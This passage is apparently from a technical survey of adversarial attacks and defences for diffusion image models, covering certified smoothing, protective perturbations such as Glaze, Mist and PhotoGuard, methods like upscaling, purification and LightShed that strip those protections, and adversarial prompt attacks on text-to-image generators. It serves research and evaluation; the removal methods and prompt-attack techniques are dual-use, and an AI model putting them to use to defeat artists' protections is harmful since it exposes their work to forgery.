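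Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and is proven to keep labelling correctly under any perturbation within a given radius. With a diffusion model as the defence, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method and 33.0% for earlier work with a specially trained denoiser. On CIFAR-10 it was 63.0% at the same radius. The advantage disappears for larger perturbations. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, the diffusion defence reached 13.1%, while the best specialised method reached 23.4%.

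These radii are small compared with the changes that ordinary attacks make. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, alters each value by only a third of a brightness step, while attackers are usually allowed four steps per value. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the proof to a guided chain of many denoising steps, but still describes a steep trade-off between the certified radius and clean accuracy.

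The proof doesn't carry over directly to generated images because it depends on a majority vote over labels. A classifier can label 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a dog photograph "dog", but 100,000 runs of an image editor produce 100,000 different pictures, so none wins a majority. Averaging the pictures would give a blur.

A weaker guarantee is possible for a yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether a detector finds a dog in it. Suppose an editor adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input picture and the property holds in a share $p$ of runs. The reasoning behind smoothing then implies that, after a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|_2$, it still holds in at least a share

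$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a perturbation one standard deviation long, the guaranteed share is 91%. For the earlier example of an 8/255 perturbation, which is about 28 standard deviations long, it is practically zero. The guarantee also covers only how often the detector gives a certain answer, so that answer may be wrong, and so may the one picture a user receives.

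### The diffusion model as the classifier

Huanran Chen and colleagues (2023) did without a separate classifier. As Li and colleagues describe it, their method uses Bayes' rule to turn a single diffusion model into a classifier. The model must accept a class label as input. If all classes are equally common, the most probable class for a picture is the one under which the picture itself is most probable. The denoising error can stand in for that probability, as it does in AdvDM, so the classifier picks

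$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

The classifier adds noise to the picture, uses the denoiser to remove the noise once with each label as input, and chooses the label that gives the smallest average error.

The main objection is the amount of computation required. Ten classes with 100 noise draws each take 1,000 passes through the denoiser, and ImageNet's thousand classes would take 100,000. Li and colleagues say the method needs thousands of times as much computation as purification, and they doubt that it can scale. They also list a test of DiffPure by Huanran Chen and colleagues that found 53.52% accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues' own test found nearly eight points less, so the attack Chen and colleagues used wasn't the strongest available.

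The diffusion classifier isn't necessarily overrated by the same amount, because it is easier to attack properly. Each error term takes one pass through the denoiser rather than a long chain of them, so an attacker can compute full gradients term by term. A tester can also hold the noise draws fixed, as Yuezhang and Wei did for purifiers. The attacker doesn't need to raise the denoising error much, because reversing the order of the two lowest errors is enough to change the label. A perturbation that hardly affects a denoiser when it edits a picture could therefore still make it misclassify that picture.

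## Protecting artworks and photographs with adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations can also be used defensively. An illustrator can add one to each picture before posting it online, hoping that a diffusion model that edits or learns from the picture will produce something useless. Two popular tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, have together been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

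Protective perturbations reverse the roles in classifier research. The picture's owner makes the perturbation, and the person who wants to edit or imitate the picture has to overcome it. Researchers haven't settled on names for the two sides. Glaze's developers call their tool a defence, while the developers of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, call theirs attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls all of them protections and the person who copies a style a forger.

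A picture's perturbation can't change once the picture is online, but a forger can respond by processing the picture, switching to another model or waiting for a better one. Most defences for classifiers failed against opponents who could likewise adapt after the defence was fixed.

### Two targets: the encoder and the denoiser

A forger can edit a picture directly, or fine-tune a model (train it further) on a few pictures by one artist until it can draw anything in that artist's style. Protection tools try to prevent this in two ways.

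PhotoGuard, Glaze and Mist target the image encoder of a latent diffusion model. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, write PhotoGuard's version as

$$\min_{d(\hat x,\,x)\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\mathcal E(\hat x)-z_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\hat x$ the protected one, $d$ a measure of the change, and $z_{\text{target}}$ the code of another picture, such as a plain grey one. The protected picture looks almost unchanged to a person, but the denoiser receives a code close to $z_{\text{target}}$.

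Glaze makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, then perturbs the original so that its encoding moves towards the copy's. A model trained on protected Munch paintings might then produce images in Van Gogh's style. Glaze picks the target style from a list of 50, at a moderate distance from the artist's own. It limits the visible change with a penalty on LPIPS rather than a cap on the change to each pixel. Mist moves the artwork's encoding towards that of one fixed, unrelated picture, and also has a mode that raises the denoising error.

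Anti-DreamBooth works only on the denoising error. Its name refers to DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a model a particular person or object. Fine-tuning lowers the denoising error on the training pictures, so it can undo a perturbation made against the original model. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between fine-tuning a copy of the model and updating the perturbation against that copy. In simplified form, it looks for

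$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal L(x+\delta;\,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ are the model's weights and $\mathcal L$ is the denoising error. Adversarial training contains the same two operations in the opposite order, with the minimum over $\theta$ outside and the maximum over $\delta$ inside. For any loss, the maximum of the minimum is never larger than the minimum of the maximum, so the owner can't gain by choosing the perturbation first and may lose a great deal.

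In Glaze's own evaluation, imitations succeeded in 96% of cases with unprotected art and in 6% with protected art. The developers claimed that both Glaze and Mist survive enlargement by an upscaling model, and that Mist also survives purification with DiffPure. Nightshade is more aggressive and is meant to damage any model that trains on the pictures, by making the model associate the artist's style with unrelated concepts.

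### Ten artists and a user study

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they protected 18 pictures, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with a standard script, and generated images for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". They assumed every picture a forger could find was protected, which favours the tools. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and Glaze, whose code isn't public, ran at its highest setting.

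The researchers compared a baseline, in which the forger does nothing about the protection, with four countermeasures: adding random noise, purifying the pictures with a diffusion model, an upscaling method, and a more complex method that needs access to the model's weights. The first three countermeasures only process the pictures before training.

Paid annotators then compared pairs of images, one imitating an artist's protected art and the other imitating the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair, choosing which image had higher quality and, separately, which better fitted the artist's style. The table gives the share of votes for the imitation of protected art, with quality first and style second. A rate of 50% would mean that the protection made no difference, and 0% would mean that it always made the imitation worse.

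| Tool | No countermeasure | Added noise | White-box method | Purification | Upscaling | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 12% / 22% | 21% / 31% | 32% / 29% | 27% / 31% | 45% / 44% | 57% / 52% |
| Glaze | 22% / 31% | 30% / 35% | 35% / 28% | 32% / 38% | 39% / 42% | 57% / 51% |
| Mist | 9% / 19% | 21% / 35% | 37% / 32% | 36% / 37% | 43% / 44% | 62% / 53% |

All three tools made imitation worse when the forger used no countermeasure, and upscaling removed most of that effect. Glaze was the weakest when no countermeasure was used. By the measure used here, its original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%, but Hönig and colleagues found 22% and 31%. They attribute the difference mainly to small changes in the fine-tuning setup. The script that Glaze's developers shared used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although they named version 2.1 in their paper, and it also imitated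 unprotected art less well.

Hönig and colleagues conclude that the best imitations are on average indistinguishable from those based on unprotected art. That conclusion depends on the last column, which compares the countermeasure annotators judged most successful for each prompt, out of four, with a single attempt on unprotected art. Picking the best of four by vote raises the success rate even if the votes are random. A forger can make several attempts and keep the best, but measuring how much protection remains would require four attempts on unprotected art too. With upscaling alone, annotators still preferred the imitation of unprotected art in 55% to 61% of votes, so a little protection survived.

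The protection also varied a lot between artists. With upscaling, the quality rate for Glaze ranged from 12% for one contemporary artist to 56% for two others. Imitations of protected art did worst for artists the model imitated badly even without protection, so a low rate isn't necessarily due to the tool. Artists can't check in advance how high their own rate will be.

The annotators were online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, not art experts. Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that would expose the tools' limits. Laypeople's judgments are still relevant because many of an illustrator's customers are laypeople, but professionals might notice differences that this study missed.

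### The disadvantage of acting first

Hönig and colleagues argue that better perturbations won't solve the problem, because the artist always has to act first. A protection must work against every fine-tuning method and every kind of processing, including those that don't exist yet, while the forger needs only one that defeats it. A company can replace a vulnerable classifier, but an artist who uploads a new version of a picture can't recall the copies that other people and web archives have already saved.

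The Glaze team had objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, relied on automated measures, and that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who weren't already well represented in the model's training data. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to address both objections. They relied on human judges, and upscaling worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

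Glaze 2.0 and a second version of Mist came out after the user study. Hönig and colleagues tried both on one artist's work, without a new user study, and found the perturbations more visible but no harder to overcome. They told the developers about their results before publication, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1. Hönig and colleagues say this version protects against the specific methods in their study, but they report no test of it. They add that all previously protected art remains exposed and that someone can adapt to version 2.1 as well.

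The update shows that owners can adapt too, but only for pictures they haven't published yet. This could help an artist who sells mainly new work in a changing style, but it does little for one whose style is already visible in hundreds of older pictures.

### Removing and detecting the perturbation

Purification defended classifiers less well than it first seemed to, because attackers learned to compute gradients through it. Someone who adds a protective perturbation to a picture can't do this, because they don't know which purifier will process the picture later. Purification is therefore much more effective against these protections than it was as a defence for classifiers.

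Xue and Chen found that pixel-space purifiers removed protective perturbations better than a latent diffusion model did. Edits of pictures protected with AdvDM at 16/255 had an FID of 297. Purifying the pictures with a latent diffusion model left the FID at 300, probably because that model has the same kind of vulnerable encoder as the editing model. An earlier pixel-space purifier lowered it to 200, and a stronger pixel-space model lowered it to 161, about the same as for edits of unprotected pictures. PhotoGuard's perturbations were harder to remove, and the earlier pixel-space purifier lowered their FID only from 375 to 220.

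*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) exploits public access to the protection tools. Anyone can run a tool on ordinary pictures to produce as many protected examples as they like, and LightShed learns from these what the perturbations look like. It can then detect a protected picture, estimate the perturbation and remove it. It detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze, and say that one model can recognise perturbations from different tools. Keeping a tool's code secret would not prevent this attack, because it needs only the tool's output.

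Detection alone isn't always bad for the artist, since a company that filtered every Nightshade picture out of its training data would be doing what many artists want. Removing the perturbations harms artists because it makes the pictures usable for training again. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a co-author, told the University of Cambridge that the team hopes to "co-evolve defenses" with other researchers and artists.

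In the tests described so far, people deliberately tried to defeat the protection. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also stud­ies what happens when the editing model isn't the one the protection targets. The researchers used six methods to make perturbations on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and ran 2,100 edits. The table shows how similar each edit was to the edit of the clean picture, in decibels of PSNR. A higher value means that less of the protection remained. Their purifier uses a diffusion transformer, a different architecture from Stable Diffusion's U-Net, and was trained without protected pictures.

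| Protection | 16/255, unpurified | 16/255, purified | 8/255, unpurified | 8/255, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| Diff-Protect | 16.0 | 19.1 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 19.3 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 19.7 |

Purifying an unprotected picture also changes the edit somewhat and gave 19.6 dB, which is the realistic ceiling for purified protected pictures. With perturbations of 8/255, all six protection methods come within about 0.2 dB of that ceiling after purification. At 16/255, PhotoGuard and Mist stay about 2 dB below it, but perturbations of that size are often visible.

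Purification also made it possible again to imitate protected art through fine-tuning and similar methods. In a test with textual inversion, an automated classifier recognised the artist's style in 0.7% of images based on Mist-protected art, 99.3% of those based on the same art after purification, and 99.7% of those based on unprotected art.

Without purification, a mismatch between versions of Stable Diffusion made little difference. The same perturbations gave PSNR values on version 2.0 within about 0.6 dB of those on version 1.5. Larger differences between models seem to matter more. Zhao and colleagues submitted protected pictures to five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report that all five edited them about as well as clean pictures. They give examples but no scores, so this evidence is weaker than the tests on Stable Diffusion.

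Zhao and colleagues point out that a single failed transfer can permanently remove a picture's protection. If a perturbation fails to transfer to another image generator, that generator can redraw the picture without it, and the clean copy can then be used in any model, including the one the owner targeted. When an adversarial example fails to transfer between classifiers, the only consequence is that the attack fails on the second classifier. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining perturbations with records of a picture's origin and enforcement by online platforms.

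### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

Some perturbations may even help the person editing the image. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) edited protected and unprotected versions of the same images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how well each result matched the prompt. If the protection had no effect, the protected version should score higher about half the time.

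For photographs protected with PhotoGuard, it scored at least as high in 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the measure and on how far the prompt departed from the original scene. The share rose to 68% to 78% when the prompt asked for a famous painting style. For artworks protected with Mist or Glaze, the share was only 54% to 57%, a small effect.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the model treats the perturbation as extra noise. The model replaces noisy regions with new content that follows the prompt, so more noise gives the prompt more influence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attacked the parts of Stable Diffusion and found instead that its outputs matched the prompt less closely, but they used other objectives and a larger perturbation budget.

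However, an image can be protected even when the edit closely matches the prompt. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a woman with the prompt "a person in handcuffs". If the result shows a convincing stranger in handcuffs, it follows the prompt perfectly, but the woman is protected because the result doesn't show her. Similarly, an artwork is protected if the edit loses the composition that the editor wanted to steal. A test therefore has to measure how much of the original remains as well as how closely the edit follows the prompt.

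### Raising the cost of misuse

Defenders often aim to make misuse harder, not to prevent it completely. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, which introduced PhotoGuard, has this aim in its title, and Kim and colleagues describe the purpose of such tools similarly. The user study gives the approach some support, since forgers who took no countermeasures produced clearly worse imitations. Many people who misuse a photograph may never try to defeat its protection.

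Removing the perturbations doesn't necessarily stay difficult. Once somebody publishes a working purifier, others can use it without understanding it, and Zhao and colleagues' purifier takes about a minute per picture on one graphics card. Hönig and colleagues add that artists can end up worse off if a false sense of security leads them to publish work they would otherwise have held back. Newer protections try to be harder to remove or to work against newer image-editing models.

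BlurGuard starts from the observation that most protective perturbations consist largely of fine, high-frequency detail, which natural photographs contain much less of. Compression and denoising remove exactly this kind of detail. BlurGuard blurs the perturbation by different amounts in different regions of the picture, and adjusts the blur to minimise

$$\Big\|\log\frac{P(\hat x)}{P(x)}\Big\|_\infty$$

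where $P$ is the picture's power at each spatial frequency, from coarse shapes to fine texture. The norm picks out the frequency band where the protected picture differs most from the original. In tests that took the best result for the forger across several removal methods, Kim and colleagues report that BlurGuard kept up to 93% of its effect on FID, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

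Their theory also suggests that a perturbation can last only if the protected picture looks at least as natural as the original. Otherwise, a perfect purifier, which would search near the protected picture for the most natural-looking one, could recover the original. Matching the frequency spectrum meets only part of this condition.

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, designed a protection against editors built on diffusion transformers. FLUX.1 Kontext, an open model of this type, processes the prompt, the source picture and the new image together, and information passes between them through attention. Shen and colleagues first tried the usual attack on the training loss, but it only blurred the result slightly and left the person's face recognisable. When they cut the attention from the new image to the source picture by hand, the person disappeared. DeContext imitates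 that cut with a perturbation that lowers the share of attention that locations in the new image place on the source picture, averaged over the network's attention layers. At every step, the method draws a new prompt from a pool of 60 so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one instruction. Shen and colleagues report that the edits still worked and the images stayed realistic, but face recognition accuracy on them fell by more than 70%.

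The usual attack fails on FLUX.1 Kontext but works on at least one other diffusion transformer, Step1X-Edit. When Zhao and colleagues used AdvDM to make perturbations directly on Step1X-Edit, the model's edits became severely distorted. Their purifier, a different diffusion transformer, removed much of the damage, reducing the FID from 126 to 53.

Resizing can also undo a protection. A phone photograph often has more than 10 million pixels, and an editor shrinks it to between 0.25 and 4 million before processing it. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, published in October 2026, show that if a perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, shrinking the width and height by a factor $s$ leaves only $1/s^2$ of that energy. At a factor of four, a sixteenth remains. The owner doesn't know $s$, so their method, SRIM, optimises for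 the worst case:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{s}\;\frac{\|\mathcal E(\mathcal R_s(x+\delta))-\mathcal E(\mathcal R_s x)\|_2}{\|\mathcal E(\mathcal R_s x)\|_2}$$

Here $\mathcal R_s$ shrinks the picture by $s$ and $\mathcal E$ is the editor's image encoder. At each step, SRIM mostly strengthens the protection at the sizes where it is currently weakest.

Guo and colleagues tested 160 photographs at a perturbation budget of only 4/255. On a small model of the FLUX.2 family, SRIM changed the edits by an LPIPS distance of 0.463 at the worst size. The best published method reached 0.192, even after Guo and colleagues adapted it to random resizing. On the largest FLUX.2 model they tested, the figures were 0.386 and 0.166. SRIM's perturbations were somewhat more visible at the sizes editors use, but SRIM kept a clear lead when they compared methods at equal visibility.

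Most of the gain came from the objective. Pushing the code away from its original value, with random resizing, already gave 0.382, compared with 0.171 for PhotoGuard's method of pulling it towards a grey picture. Since an untargeted attack can be this effective, the lack of a target probably doesn't explain why attacks on Stable Diffusion's encoder looked so weak in the component-by-component test. The results also support the view that the encoder remains a weak point in newer latent models, since SRIM attacks only the encoder and never runs the denoiser. One perturbation therefore works on every editor that shares the encoder, but the image's owner needs access to that encoder, which the makers of closed editors don't normally provide.

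Compression still weakens SRIM. In a smaller test with 40 photographs, ordinary image compression lowered its worst-case effect from 0.398 to 0.150, and the harshest processing that Guo and colleagues tried lowered it to 0.077. The earlier methods did no better under that processing, with effects between 0.053 and 0.070. Zhao and colleagues note that routine processing can unintentionally weaken a protection, so a photograph may lose much of its protection before a forger sees it.

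## Changing the prompt: from DALL-E 2's nonsense words to typing errors

Most people who use an image generator type a prompt and never upload a picture. An attacker can also change the prompt, even on a closed model whose weights are private. In one of the first reported cases, Daras and Dimakis (2022) typed "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into DALL-E 2 and got pictures of birds (*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*).

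### Nonsense words that produce birds

Daras and Dimakis had found the phrase in one of DALL-E 2's pictures. The model couldn't spell, so its signs and subtitles usually contained gibberish. They asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the gibberish as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced insects or other pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When they joined the bird and insect phrases with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating insects.

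Daras and Dimakis called this a hidden vocabulary. They suspected that the phrases are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, which would give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to that of "bird", but they didn't test this. They acknowledged that reliable phrases were hard to find. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the bird phrase, because it kept working in several drawing styles, although it sometimes produced flying insects.

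Millière (2022) offered a simpler explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. CLIP's text encoder first splits rare words into common fragments, and "Apoploe" shares its first fragments with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. The phrase may produce birds because it contains pieces of bird names.

If fragments are enough, people should be able to build such words on purpose. Millière combined the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. The same method worked for insects, rabbits, cliffs and aeroplanes. It also worked when he cut the words at places where CLIP's tokenizer wouldn't, so a made-up word doesn't have to share exact fragments with a real one. Even a general resemblance can be enough. "Woldenbüchel" produced pictures of German or Austrian villages, and invented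 Latin species names produced pictures of living things. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks rather like a Latin species name, which could be part of why it works.

Some of the made-up words also worked on DALL-E mini, an unrelated model that splits words differently and doesn't use diffusion. "Maripofarterling" produced butterflies on both models, but "Farpapmaripterling", built from the same four languages, produced butterflies on DALL-E 2 and mushrooms on DALL-E mini. Millière shows sample pictures but gives no success rates, so it's hard to know how often such words have the same effect on another model.

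These words aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they weren't made by slightly changing an original prompt. It's also unclear what the correct picture for "uccoisegeljaros" would be, and a reader who knows some Italian might guess birds too. Made-up words can get past filters that block particular words, but that is a separate subject. Testing robustness requires an ordinary prompt, a small change to it, and a rule for what counts as small.

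### What counts as a small change to a prompt

Text has no equivalent of a pixel budget such as 8/255. The smallest possible change is a whole character, which can be enough to alter the request. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell". A model that draws a bell for the second prompt has made no mistake. "Daog" is obviously misspelled, but most people would still know to draw a dog. In pictures, an invisible change usually leaves the correct answer the same. In text, hiding the change and preserving the correct answer are separate requirements, and preserving the answer matters more.

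Researchers have tried several substitutes for the pixel budget:

- Edit distance counts the characters that someone must insert, delete or replace. It's easy to compute but says little about meaning. "Ball" and "bell" are one edit apart, while "photo" and "photograph" are five apart and mean the same.
- An appended string leaves the original prompt intact and adds a fixed number of characters or word pieces at the end. The original request is still there, but the addition can contain a request of its own.
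- Realistic errors limit the attacker to mistakes that people make when typing. These usually preserve the meaning, with exceptions such as "bell".
- An unchanged subject word means that the attacker may alter anything except the noun for the requested object. The rest of the prompt can then change a great deal.
- Similarity in a text encoder's vector space is the closest to a norm ball, but it depends on an encoder that may itself be easy to mislead.

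The success rates below come from different budgets, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack or a weaker model.

### Five characters aimed at CLIP

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, added a single "word" of five characters to the end of the prompt. Their attacker can read the weights of the text encoder $\tau$ but never runs the image generator. For a prompt $x$, the attacker looks for the altered prompt $x'$ whose text vectors are least similar to the original ones:

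$$\min_{x'}\;\cos\big(\tau(x),\,\tau(x')\big)$$

This is the counterpart of pushing a picture's latent code away from its original value. It also takes less computation than an earlier attack that judged each candidate prompt by the pictures it produced, which needed 10,000 queries to the model.

They tried three search methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: a greedy search for the best characters, a version of PGD adapted to text, and a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates a set of candidates and keeps the best. ChatGPT wrote 20 prompts, and the model generated ten images for each. The table shows the average CLIP score between the images and the text, here on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the last column, the attacker wanted to remove one object, and the score measures how strongly that object is still present.

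| Added characters | Match with the original prompt | Match with the object to remove |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Five random characters barely lowered the match with the prompt, while the five most effective ones lowered it about twelve times as much. Deliberately chosen changes also harm image classifiers far more than random ones do, so this finding carries over. PGD's position as the standard attack does not carry over, because a genetic algorithm did better here. Part of the reason is probably that a gradient describes the effect of a very small step, and changing one character to another is never a very small step.

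To remove one object, Zhuang and colleagues first identified which parts of the text vectors represent it. For "a young man", they took ten sentences that ended in "and a young man", deleted those words from each and recorded how every number in the text vector changed. They kept only the numbers that moved in the same direction in all ten sentences, which would happen by chance for about one number in 500. In the attack, they then tried to change only those numbers. In their examples, the chosen object disappeared and the rest of the scene largely remained.

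Adding a string beginning with "E" to the end of the prompt "a black bicycle against a brick wall" made Stable Diffusion draw something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*. But adding only "E" or "WALLE" didn't change the picture, and writing "wall-E" rarely produced a robot. The score fell from 0.293 to 0.217 with the full string and stayed between 0.285 and 0.297 with the simpler ones. The film title may have influenced what the model drew, but it doesn't explain the attack's strength.

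### Changing everything except the subject

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues treated the generator and an image classifier as one long network and attacked the classifier's answer. Their method, ATM, may replace or add words but has to leave the noun for the requested object in place. For each position it learns a probability for every word in the vocabulary, using a smooth approximation of a random choice so that gradients can flow back from the picture to the words. It minimises

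$$\max\Big(0,\; h_y - \max_{i\neq y} h_i + \kappa\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is the score that a CLIP-based classifier gives the picture for class $i$, $y$ is the requested class and $\kappa$ is a margin. This loss comes from research on classifiers. Two further terms reward prompts that read fluently and stay close to the original in meaning.

The researchers tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Short prompts had the form "A photo of [class]", and ChatGPT wrote the long ones. The reported success rates are 91.1% for short prompts and 81.2% for long ones. The table also gives results for random changes and a shorter search. Similarity is the cosine between CLIP's text vectors for the original and altered prompts, so 1 means no change.

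| Prompts | Change | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM, 100 steps | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | ATM, 50 steps | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| Long | ATM, 100 steps | 81.2% | 0.84 |

The 91.1% success rate is weak evidence that the attack is good, because random changes of about the same size succeed in 79.2% of cases. The best evidence for ATM is the 50-step search on long prompts, which changed the prompts less than the random method did, as measured by CLIP, and succeeded 27 points more often. Searching for longer didn't always help, since 150 steps succeeded in only 67.2% of cases. An attack on a classifier normally keeps the strongest perturbation it has found, so more steps shouldn't make it weaker.

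Many of the successful prompts also ask for something different. For "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather", Stable Diffusion drew a feather in the shape of a salmon. The prompt asks for both things, so this is a real failure, but the model failed at combining two objects rather than at ignoring a meaningless disturbance. For "a photo of a bat and a ball", the model drew a baseball bat, which many people would expect, instead of the animal. Some of the altered long prompts, such as one for an upholstered "couch of weapons", aren't sensible requests.

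Du and colleagues also show that word order matters. In their description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" made the model draw a pistol, but replacing "Dutch", which comes later in the text, with "pistol" still produced clogs. Both altered prompts contained the noun "clogs", so keeping the subject word does not always preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

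An attack has to make the model fail more often than it does on unaltered prompts, but Du and colleagues don't report that baseline failure rate. It could be considerable, because ImageNet includes many similar dog breeds and birds that a classifier can confuse. Some of the reported successes could therefore be ordinary failures.

To find out, a tester has to generate many pictures from the original prompt and many from the altered one, with different random seeds, and compare the failure rates. Suppose the original prompt fails in 20 of 200 pictures and the altered one in 40 of 200. The difference between 10% and 20% has a standard error of

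$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, so it's unlikely to be chance.

The calculation assumes the tester chose the altered prompt beforehand, but an attack tries many prompts and keeps those that appear to work. ATM, for example, generates up to 100 candidates per class and saves the ones whose images the classifier gets wrong. If a harmless rewording fails in 10% of draws, about ten of 100 such candidates would pass this filter by chance. Testers can correct for this by selecting prompts with one set of seeds and measuring their failure rate with another.

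Testers also need a third group of pictures, made from prompts with random changes of the same size. The original prompt shows how often the model fails anyway, and the random changes show how much any disturbance adds to that. Only the difference in failures between the random and the chosen changes is due to the search. Zhuang and colleagues report all three, which makes their small experiment easier to interpret than the much larger one with ATM.

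### Typing errors

People make typing errors by accident, so a model that can't handle them has a problem even if nobody attacks it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao et al., 2023) limits its changes to three kinds of mistakes: keyboard slips, characters replaced by similar-looking ones, and words spelled as they sound. Without using the model's weights, Gao and colleagues searched for errors that shift the whole distribution of generated pictures rather than a single picture.

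The typing errors they found made the pictures match the prompts less closely, and they checked the results with human raters. However, many of the changes they made by hand had no effect. An attacker therefore has to search for a harmful typing error, and the average user may seldom make one. They also found that replacing whole words tended to change the meaning of the prompt, which is a good reason to restrict the attack to misspellings.

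Gao and colleagues argue that their attack doesn't work through the text encoder alone. Their evidence is weak, since they compare two slopes and contradict themselves about which is larger. The question is also hard to answer in principle because, as with the robot policies, the denoiser receives the prompt only through the encoder.

Du and colleagues encoded "a photo of a mountain" and "a photo of a peafowl" separately and gave the denoiser both sets of vectors, so the encoder could not mix up the two prompts. Even so, almost nothing of the mountain appeared in the picture. They suggest that the outline of a peafowl forms earlier in the denoising process, which leaves no room for the mountain. This is only one pair of objects, but it shows that the denoiser can lose an object that the text encoder has represented properly.

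For typing errors, a tester could compare two models with the same frozen text encoder but different denoisers. A misspelled prompt would give both the same text vectors. If only one model generated the wrong image, the encoder alone couldn't explain the error.

### The share of errors that do no harm

An attack shows that at least one harmful error exists. Someone who runs a picture service may care more about how often ordinary errors cause trouble. For a prompt $x$, Zhang, Tang and colleagues write the probabilistic definition of robustness as

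$$R(x)=\sum_{x'}\Pr(x')\;\mathbb 1\big[Pr(Y\mid X=x')=Pr(Y\mid X=x)\big]$$

Here $\Pr(x')$ is the chance that a random error turns $x$ into $x'$, $\Pr(Y\mid X=x)$ is the distribution of pictures for the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the distributions for $x$ and $x'$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The sum includes only altered prompts whose CLIP text vectors stay close enough to the original's, which is meant to exclude cases like "bell". The errors are random insertions, deletions, replacements, swaps and wrong keys in about 10% of the words, or one word in a 12-word sentence such as "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass".

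In practice, Zhang, Tang and colleagues generate a sample of pictures from each prompt and use the CLIP score to compare them with the original text. An error counts as harmful if the scores for the altered prompt are significantly lower. This test is more lenient than the definition, because an error that changed every picture from a painting to a photograph would count as harmless if the CLIP scores stayed the same.

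As an example, suppose someone tests 200 random errors on one prompt, and 184 turn out to be harmless. The estimate $\hat R$ is 92%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its true value, gives a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence:

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 200}}\;\approx\; 0.92-0.09 \;=\; 0.83$$

The model therefore meets an 80% target on this prompt but not a 90% target. If the estimate stayed at 92%, confirming that the model meets the 90% target would take about 3,750 typing errors. At 50 pictures per error, even the smaller test needs 10,000 pictures for one prompt.

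To reduce this computation, ProTIP examines the pictures for each error in batches and stops when the error is clearly harmful, or when more pictures are unlikely to show any harm. It also uses a version of the bound that remains valid when a tester checks it repeatedly, so testing can end as soon as the model meets the target. With the fixed bound above, checking after every error and stopping when the result looked favourable would make the 95% confidence misleading.

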